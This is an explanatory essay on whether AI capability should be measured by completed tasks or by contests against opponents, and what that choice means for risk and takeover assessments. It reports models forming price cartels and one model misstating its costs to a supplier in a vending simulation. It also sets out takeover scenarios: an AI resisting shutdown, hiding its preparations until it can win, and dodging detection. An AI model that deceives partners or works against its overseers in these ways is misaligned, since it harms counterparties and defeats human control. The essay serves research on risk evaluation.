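# Measuring AI capability by contests or by tasks, and how the choice changes risk assessments

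## What it means to measure capability by tasks or by contests

AI developers, governments and independent researchers test AI systems to find out what they can do and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. Some tests measure how much of a given job a system completes, while others measure whether it beats an opponent. The two approaches can rank the same systems differently, so the choice between them affects which systems look dangerous.

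In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model works alone to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 over five runs and ranked third on the leaderboard. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing machines, it made less money than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not among the top five in the solo test.

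That is one result from a noisy simulation, and a later one points the other way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models. The company ran each model alone six times, then ran all three against one another in four games. GPT-6 Sol led the solo runs with $14,428, against $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, and it also won three of the four games. Claude Opus 5.5 moved ahead of Grok 4.7 in competition, but by only $164. All three models earned less in competition than alone.

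Readers can easily confuse the two tests because both end in a dollar figure. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a three-model competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the model's average when it works alone. The article seems to have presented a task score as a contest result.

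A task measure of capability records how much of its assigned work a system completes to a stated standard when nobody is resisting. It is cooperative only in the sense that the system does what a person asks; skill at cooperating with other agents is a separate subject. A contest measure is adversarial and records how often the system beats an opponent whose aims conflict with its own.

Some tests are part task and part contest. The solo vending test is mostly a task, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark by a research group that tracks AI progress, lists adversarial suppliers among its features. The model has to bargain with these simulated businesses, which try to charge it more. The arena is not a pure contest either. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, and sellers who fix prices together stop opposing each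 other while the deal holds.

### Harm, opponents and adaptation

People who call a test adversarial may mean that its goal would harm someone, that it contains an opponent, or that the opponent adapts. These are separate properties. Chess has an opponent but a harmless goal, while a request to write working malware in an empty test environment has a harmful goal but no opponent.

Adaptation is the property people most often overlook. An adaptive opponent changes strategy in response to what the system does. A chess program that always plays the same way responds to each move but does not adapt, so a challenger who finds one winning line can use it to win every time. A human rival who lost that way would prepare something else. A single benchmark can include both kinds of opponent. In *CodeClash*, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), models write programs that play against each other. Rival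 models revise their programs between rounds, while the human-written programs on a separate ladder do not change.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, usually with the model's safeguards off. Judging by the formats in common use, most of these evaluations have a harmful goal and no opponent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes question-answering and capture-the-flag exercises among its categories of cyber evaluation. In capture the flag, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a prepared target, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text. The target may contain real defences built beforehand, but during the test nobody notices the intrusion, closes the hole or cuts off the connection.

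Such an evaluation is therefore a task measure in form, whatever the task. A high score is evidence that the model can carry out the steps of an attack, but much weaker evidence that the attack would succeed against people trying to stop it.

Some cyber benchmarks are even less like contests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticises those that consist of a fixed dataset with no live environment, and recommends regular updates to keep benchmarks in line with current attacks. Each new version would bring defenders' progress into the test, but the target would still not react while a model was attacking it.

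General accounts of AI testing have the same gap. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into seven elements, none of which is an opponent: the target, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement and the analysis of results. The framework is based on the designs of numerous existing evaluations, so the omission is some evidence that ordinary evaluations usually lack an opponent too. The closest the paper comes is red teaming, in which people try one attack after another on a model until something makes it misbehave. Red teaming does have an adaptive opponent, but that opponent attacks the model to test its safeguards.

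The table sets out the common formats against the three properties.

| Format | What happens | Harmful goal? | Opponent? | Does the opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | The model answers questions, for instance on malware or network protocols, and the tester marks them against a key. | Sometimes | No | – |
| Software tasks | The model repairs a reported fault in a real codebase, and automated tests check the repair. | No | No | – |
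| Computer-use tasks | The model operates a desktop or a website to finish a piece of office work or an errand. | Rarely | No | – |
| Capture the flag | The model exploits a weakness in a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string. | Yes | No | – |
| Cyber range | The model attempts a whole multi-step attack on a simulated network. | Yes | Usually not | – |
| Uplift trial | People attempt a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with or without the AI, and the tester compares the groups. | Yes | No | – |
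| Preference voting | Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. | No | A rival, but one who cannot interfere | No |
| Coding tournament | Models write programs that play against each other. | No | Yes | Yes, if rivals can revise their programs |
| Wargame | People or models take opposing sides in a simulated conflict. | Varies | Yes | Usually |
| Red teaming | People search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. | Yes | Yes, with the model as target | Yes |

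Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than with the tools already available. Carro and colleagues class uplift studies as impact evaluations rather than capability evaluations. In impact evaluations, human subjects take part and the AI's help is the treatment under test. A model could score well on its own and still add little for a person who already has a good search engine and a textbook.

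### Scores for tasks

The simplest task score is the success rate:

success rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted

Each benchmark needs a rule for what counts as completing a task. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses SWE-bench as its representative example of a coding benchmark. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs automated tests on the model's code changes. In the first published results, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the reports. OSWorld, a test of computer use, sets 369 tasks on a virtual machine, ranging from office work to changes in the operating system.

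Chance moves a success rate by more than people tend to expect. If a model completes 30 of 40 tasks, its rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a model that scores 70% may be just as good. Other errors would remain even with more tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a benchmark overstates ability when its questions have leaked into the model's training data. A benchmark understates ability when the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, is weak. For some models, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out greater cyber capabilities than testing before release had found.

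A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, and 75% on one set cannot be compared with 75% on another. The time horizon deals with this by placing tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. They fitted a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. One way to write that curve is:

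P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and k controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A model with h = 2 hours and k = 1 completes two-hour tasks half the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 30 minutes or less. Both two hours (at 50% success) and 30 minutes (at 80%) are correct time horizons for this model, so a time horizon means little without its success rate.

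### Scores for contests

The simplest contest score is a win rate. Its weakness is obvious: a player can raise it by meeting worse opponents. The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, corrects for the strength of the opposition. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the result. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, then A's expected score against B, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

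E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

Suppose A has a rating of 1400 and B has 1200. With a 200-point gap, A should win about 76% of the time. Now let both improve by 300 points, to 1700 and 1500. The gap is still 200, so A should still win about 76% of the time, and someone who saw only their results against each other would find no change. But if a third player, C, was level with B at 1200 and has stayed there, A should now beat C about 95% of the time.

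If these were AI systems that had also attempted a fixed set of tasks, the task score would rise in both cases, provided the tasks drew on the same skills and were not already too easy. Whether A has become more dangerous depends on whether the people it might be used against resemble B, who kept pace, or C, who did not.

A's win rate can also fall without any loss of ability. If B gains 300 points and A gains none, A's expected win rate falls from 76% to 36%, while its task score stays the same.

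The Elo formula and the time-horizon curve are the same function. Replacing A's rating with the model's horizon and B's rating with the length of the task, both on a logarithmic scale, turns the Elo formula into the time-horizon curve. A task therefore behaves like an opponent that never improves. A contest measure differs because the opponent can get better, so a win rate against a frozen opponent, such as a chess program that nobody updates, works much like a task score even though the test looks like a contest.

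Elo ratings have no natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding the same amount to every rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. A rating of 1400 is therefore meaningless without the pool of players it came from. The paper could use perfect play as its zero because an existing program played the game perfectly on small boards. Every other rating then measured the distance from perfect play. Cyber defence and military strategy have no perfect player to anchor a scale.

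Researchers also compute Elo ratings without a contest, using preference votes in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Each model "wins" or "loses", but neither can hinder the other, and the rating reflects how well each does the task in the judge's opinion.

### When strengths run in a circle

One rating per player is enough to predict results only if the players can be ranked from strongest to weakest. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. If every pair meets equally often, each player wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even match for every pair, although the winner of each match is certain.

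*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo can reproduce a set of results. When each win probability p is expressed as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), A's log-odds against C must equal A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C. This fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because the sum is positive but A's log-odds against C are negative.

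Elo can mispredict win rates even when no agents beat each other in a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear. But a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points and a 52% rate to a lead of 14, which would put A 49 points above C and predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. Ratings that matched the 90% would get the close pairings wrong.

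How much circularity matters depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes the strategy game StarCraft II as having circular parts, but finds that the ordinary ordering still seems to hold for many players. The simulations in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) suggest that detailed win probabilities can contain some circularity even in games where nobody would suspect it. Elo is an adequate summary when there is little circularity, and it is least reliable when players specialise.

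Ratings also depend on the mix of opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* explains that near-copies of one agent can distort everyone's rating. If nine more scissors players join the three players above, the rock player's rating rises sharply, even though it plays exactly as before. Similarly, padding a benchmark with near-duplicates of one easy task inflates the score of any model that can do that task.

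When strengths are circular, a risk assessment may have no single answer to "how good is this system at attacking?" A system that excels at tricking employees might get into a company with flawless software and careless staff, but fail against one with flawed software and careful staff. A single rating would average the two. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes a multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a few extra numbers to capture the circular part. A simpler option is to publish the whole table of who beat whom. Both approaches need results against each kind of opponent, and neither covers kinds that weren't tested.

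### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A measure of capability is not yet a measure of risk. A common framework in national security, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI, writes risk as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat take effect. Consequence is the harm that results. One of the framework's examples is polio. Vaccination reduced people's vulnerability and the effective threat so much that the overall risk fell greatly, even though the virus still exists.

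A task measure informs only the capability part of the threat factor. Uplift also belongs to that part, since it measures how much capability the AI adds to an actor who already has some. Neither measures the weaknesses of a particular hospital or power grid.

A contest measures threat and vulnerability together. An attacker that wins 80% of the time may be very strong, or its opponents may be very weak. To find out which, a tester has to vary the opponent and keep the attacker the same. But a contest can also reflect improvements in defense that a task score misses. If attackers become twice as capable and defenders halve their weaknesses, as when A and B both gain 300 points, the product of threat and vulnerability stays the same, whereas a task score would show only the attackers' gain.

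Neither measure covers intention. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is its disposition, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it can do. In the vending test, for example, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35. Andon Labs found this by reading the model's emails and reasoning, and could never have found it from the bank balance. Neither measure covers consequences either. A model may break into a simulated network in an hour, but how many people an attack on a real one would hurt depends on what the network controls and how fast its operators can restore it.

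People who study AI safety also focus on different dangers. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three: accidents involving failures and brittle systems, attacks by adversaries, and AI systems that become hard to control. It argues that accidents have shaped much of the safety literature, whereas many questions of global risk are adversarial by nature. Task measures suit the study of accidents well because an accident has no opponent. How well they suit the other two is disputed.

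The formula is a rule of thumb, as the Federation of American Scientists itself warns, because its factors change as attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defences. Attackers also choose their targets, so the average weakness of all hospitals matters less than the weakness of the one they pick. A contest with an adaptive opponent captures some of this within the length of a test. Checking the result against real attacks is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of attackers using AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show with confidence whether AI caused a given trend.

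## The view that capability means prevailing over opponents

Some researchers fear that AI systems could one day take control of the world from people. They think that measures of useful work are a bad guide to whether such systems would win. They argue that a takeover would be a conflict, because people would try to stop it, and that the outcome would depend on how strong a system was compared with its opponents. A system could become strong enough to win before it had done much for the economy, or long afterwards, so its usefulness would be a poor warning sign.

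### Why a takeover would be a conflict

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a nuclear meltdown with an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up. The AI might well try to avoid being stopped, since staying switched on, like having money and computers, would help with almost any goal. An AI with no interest in power could still do great damage, but Carlsmith thinks people would have a much better chance of containing it because it would not resist them.

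Carlsmith therefore defines a system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system that only translated documents better than any human probably wouldn't qualify, however much its users valued it.

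This definition combines the two approaches, since a tester could check most of the skills with task measures, but Carlsmith chose them for their value in a conflict. He admits that the standard is imprecise, because the skills that bring power change with society and technology. He also set the threshold low enough to include some systems that would pose little threat, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

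### Strength compared with everyone else's

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines an AI's capabilities relative to its opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI that wrote better malware than any human programmer would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with their own AI tools, could keep it out. Economic productivity is on the list because an AI could spend the money it made on taking over.

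Bostrom calls a winning position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an agent has this advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The book also includes a measure of capability without opponents, which is whether a patient, well-coordinated actor with no rivals could use its abilities to take over much of the reachable universe. This threshold appears to be low, and humanity's present intelligence already meets it. The threshold for a superpower is very high, and much of the difference is due to opponents.

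Carlsmith likewise holds that an AI's bid for power would depend on the opposition as well as its own ability. A skilled hacking system would face the defences of its own time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that people with AI tools could compete with such a system. Outperforming the best individual human is also much easier than outperforming the best human organisations with the best equipment.

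An AI could be stronger without being more intelligent. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical system that can do roughly what a remote worker can. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. These figures come from a speculative model of computing costs, and the scenario assumes that the copies would coordinate against people. But task scores leave out the number of copies, so a model that matched a good engineer on every task would get the same score whether its developer ran ten copies or ten million.

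Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to give strength a unit. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the idea that a powerful mind steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To measure its power, one ranks all possible outcomes by the mind's preferences and counts those at least as good as the outcome it got. With equally likely outcomes, the power in bits is:

power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

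If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system gets its fourth choice, its power is log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits. More bits mean a result this good would be less likely to happen by chance.

The formula compares the result with chance and has no term for an opponent, so it applies in the same way to a well-written play and a won war. An opponent affects the measurement only by changing the result. If a rival with opposed preferences is also steering, and the system now gets only its 512th choice, its measured power falls to 1 bit, although it is as able as before. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems.

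In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so the measure did not yet single out intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence means *efficient* optimisation across many domains. Someone testing a model has to separate intelligence from wealth and power to learn what the model itself contributes, but someone who only wants to know who would win can ignore the difference, because wealth also helps people win.

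Other critics doubt that intelligence turns into power so easily. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to people as people compare to mice, but Davis asks whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

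*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power comes more from the authority and trust needed to get many people to collaborate. Bostrom and Carlsmith can reply that their lists include manipulation and persuasion, and that an AI could work through people who already have authority. Even so, the objection weakens the case for using strategy games as tests, because a model's win rate at Go is weak evidence of whether a general would take its orders.

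### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who doubt that an AI could beat humanity often ask how it would win. Yudkowsky replies that one can know who will win without knowing how. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a weak chess player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. The weak player would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, but can still predict that Kasparov would beat that grandmaster. Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, is a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport across an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, but knows that they will arrive at the airport.

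Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but its success in achieving its goals becomes easier to predict. The book compares humanity's chances against a superintelligence to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment against a modern army, in a passage quoted in a Lawfare review.

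As the argument shows, failing to imagine how an AI would win is no evidence that it would lose, just as a novice's failure to see Kasparov's next move is no evidence against Kasparov. But predicting the outcome requires knowing the agent's goals and abilities in advance. The visitor must know that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well and knows the city. In chess, everyone knows what the players want, and a long record of games shows how good they are. No AI has a record of conflicts with humanity. The analogy therefore explains what would follow if an AI were far superior, but it cannot establish that any particular AI is.

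Chess players also start with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested what happens when they don't by playing against a program, Stockfish 14. By titotal's estimate, titotal was rated about 1100 and the program 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game between them. Removing some of the program's pieces changed the results.

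| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| Queen | 30% | About 90% |

The samples are small. The queen result comes from ten games, and with the rook missing, titotal needed about 50 games to win once. An extra queen still clearly outweighed a rating gap of more than 2,400 points, so ratings earned with equal material did not predict the winner of those games.

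According to titotal, a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any advantage in intelligence. People might have such an advantage over a rogue AI that they caught early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers. But resources are worth more to a player who knows how to use them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international-master level and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The value of humanity's armies and factories would likewise depend on how well people used them.

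Stockfish's developers built it for ordinary games, so a program trained to play from behind might do better with the same pieces missing. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, and titotal accepts that all three favour the more intelligent side. One reader replied that a superintelligence would not let people find out about the fight until it had secured victory. The dispute is then about whether people would notice in time, which no rating can measure.

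*Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI could have obvious weaknesses and still win a fight for control of the future. It draws an analogy with the chess program Stockfish, which misreads some positions that humans understand easily but is rated over 800 points above the human record. A list of tasks that a model fails is therefore weak reassurance, unless its opponents can steer the conflict towards those tasks.

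### When usefulness lags behind strength

Useful work may not serve as a warning, because it need not grow in step with strength, as Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Forecasters had been using world economic output to define their milestones. One common definition of transformative AI, for example, is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should instead care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

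AI would cause both events, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays:

date growth speeds up = date AI gains the abilities for growth + time to spread them through the economy

date of no return = date AI gains the abilities for takeover + time to use them

The two dates need not coincide, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the second might come first. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run could be worth the price as the secret strategist of a political faction, whereas AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can automate ordinary jobs. Conquest can also be faster than developing new products and building factories, which takes years. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And if only a small group of researchers opposed an AI, it might not have to conquer anything at first. Convincing the authorities to ignore them might be enough, because the AI's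 position would then improve with time.

European expansion is a loose historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on Kokotajlo's reading world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies. A commenter on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output, but thought that most of his points still held with that measure.

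One objection is that some extra growth would probably come before takeover, because there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not speed up until AI had automated, say, 30% of human tasks (a guess), and that by then it might have mastered enough of them for at least one route to takeover. He accepts that the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output.

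In Karnofsky's scenario the order is reversed, and AI becomes strong because it is useful. Because AI is profitable, people create huge numbers of copies, install them throughout the economy and perhaps give them control of robots and weapons. Kokotajlo allows for this order too, since he claims only that growth and danger are loosely linked.

His argument is stronger against economic statistics than against task measures. A technology affects world output only after companies have bought and installed it, whereas testers can give a model tasks, including hacking and persuasion, as soon as its training ends. A task measure might therefore detect a dangerous ability that appeared before any economic boom, but it would not show whether the ability was enough to overcome resistance.

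### Independence from people

In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone based on self-sufficiency rather than usefulness or victory. Cotra defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips, operate the robots that did this work, and eventually find substitutes for whatever ran out. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked these abilities, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

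OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while Cotra's milestone concerns whether AIs still need people. Her milestone doesn't involve a contest, because in the thought experiment the people are gone and nobody resists. It also depends on what people have let AI do. A model might be able to run a power grid, but if people had run every grid until they disappeared, the AIs would struggle to keep the power on. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can.

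The milestone matters directly for one kind of takeover, because AIs that killed everyone before they could manage alone would bring about their own end too. But as Cotra acknowledges, AIs might also take control and make people keep the power plants running, so not every takeover requires self-sufficiency. She considered forecasting more directly whether AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but rejected that question as much more confusing, partly because it's unclear what counts as a takeover. Two forecasters could agree on every future event and still disagree about whether secret influence over a government qualified.

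In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides AI's progress toward independence into stages, defined by what would happen to a sector's output if people or machines disappeared. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can produce anything at all without people, *parity* when removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

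Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units, and people alone could produce 40. If AI alone could produce 5, it is adequate but below parity. If it could produce 60, it has passed parity, though removing the people would still reduce output by 40 units. At supremacy, AI alone would produce more than 100, because people had become a hindrance. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner worsens a strong program's results unless they defer to it on every move.

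A technology can be enormously useful without being able to work independently, as farm machinery shows. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because machines are not yet adequate to run a farm alone.

The gap between parity and supremacy could decide a conflict, because AIs that turned against people would lose something by doing without them at parity but nothing at supremacy. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years of her post, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Supremacy in *producing* AI, which includes chip factories and power plants, would come after that and, she thinks, bring supremacy in practically any physical contest with a measurable result. Every country would then depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially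 take over the world if they wanted to.

That conclusion treats the AI systems as one side. If armies of AIs served different countries and remained loyal, people might contribute nothing to the fighting and still have powerful allies. Carlsmith says competing AI systems might fight one another or cooperate. But rivalry among them would not necessarily save people. Kokotajlo points out that the European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other.

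### Stand-ins for a test nobody can run

Measuring AI capability by contests requires contests to observe, and nobody can stage a trial war between AI and humanity. Failed attempts would be informative. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when people catch a weaker system lying, breaking out of a test environment or seizing resources. But he expects fewer of these as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. A period without warning shots could then mean that systems had become safer, or that they had become better at choosing when to act. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be benign while it prepares covertly, and during that stage it could pass any test that relied on it to show its full strength.

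Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned system would eventually become self-sufficient, and watching for steps in that direction. Another approach is to measure the skills that a takeover would probably require. In January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that collects existing benchmark results for this purpose. It tracks nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, including cyber-offence, deception, political strategy and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and relates them to four takeover scenarios (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*).

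Most of the scores are the percentage of benchmark questions a model answers correctly, so the site uses task measures as evidence about a contest. Its makers say they often don't know how the newest models score, and that nobody had run RepliBench, a test of self-copying, for almost a year. They also say they don't know what level of any capability would be dangerous, and don't always know how to measure it. Otto says a score of 100% doesn't really mean that a takeover is possible.

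Such percentages can be arbitrary. At launch, a model scored 100% on TakeOverBench's time-horizon scale if it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. METR's Thomas Kwa objected that METR did not consider eight hours enough for a takeover and that its working lower bound was 40. A week after the launch, the site switched to 40 hours, which would have cut the score of a model with an eight-hour horizon from 100% to 20%.

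Kwa then softened the claim, calling 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold. He pointed out that people cannot really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. To do the equivalent while continuously evading detection, he said, AI systems with a 40-hour horizon would have to overcome many of their current disadvantages, such as being bad at adversarial settings.

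## The view that capability means useful work done for people

TakeOverBench uses task scores because nobody can stage the contest its makers worry about. Many people who build and test AI would choose task scores anyway. In their view, a system's capability is how much useful work it can do for the people who use it, and a risk assessment should start with that work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without being able to defeat anyone, and would probably fail to meet it if it could plan a coup but couldn't do ordinary work such as keeping a firm's accounts.

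### Why start with work

Task measures are easier to repeat than contests. Two testers who give a model the same tasks, tools and time should get similar scores, and they can use the same tasks on next year's model. Paid work also allows comparison with humans, because somebody knows how long the job takes, what it costs and what a client would reject.

Task scores also follow what developers train for. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting. A new ability is therefore likely to appear early in scores on tasks with checkable answers, but those scores can make a model look better than it is at work that is hard to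 check.

For risk assessment, the most important argument is that useful and harmful work require many of the same skills. To repair a company's software, a model must read unfamiliar code, keep track of a long job and recover from mistakes. A criminal breaking into a hospital's network would need a model with the same skills, and a misaligned system would use them too. If a model can't finish a day's programming unaided, it probably can't carry out a week-long intrusion, even against weak defences. But a model that can do the programming might still fail against people who are trying to stop it.

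The engineer Eric Drexler gave the view a theoretical basis in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argues that AI research progresses by automating particular tasks, including those of AI research itself, and so produces a growing collection of services. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services on request. Each does a bounded job with limited time and computing power. Together they could surpass people in every field, although none of them needs to be an agent with long-term goals of its own. It is natural to measure such services by how well they do their jobs, and much of the danger comes from what people ask them to do.

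Drexler's forecast that AI would develop as a collection of narrow services has held up only partly. Companies sell AI for particular jobs, but the leading products are general models that can work as agents for hours. Users still give these agents bounded tasks. A task score measures whether an agent can finish such a task, but not whether it would stay within the task's bounds.

### How long a task a model can finish

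The best-known task measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years' relevant experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
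3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computation.
4. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and staff re-score them.
5. METR fits a success curve to the results and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons.

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November it published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person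 about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The two results are consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, and the reports are 20 months apart, or one doubling about every three and a half months. Kwa's tentative warning threshold for takeover is also 40 hours, about a working week. But METR's tasks have no opponent, so reaching 40 hours does not show that models have become better in adversarial settings.

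The horizon, which people often misread, measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are more like new hires or freelancers than employees who know the project. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely a takeover is.

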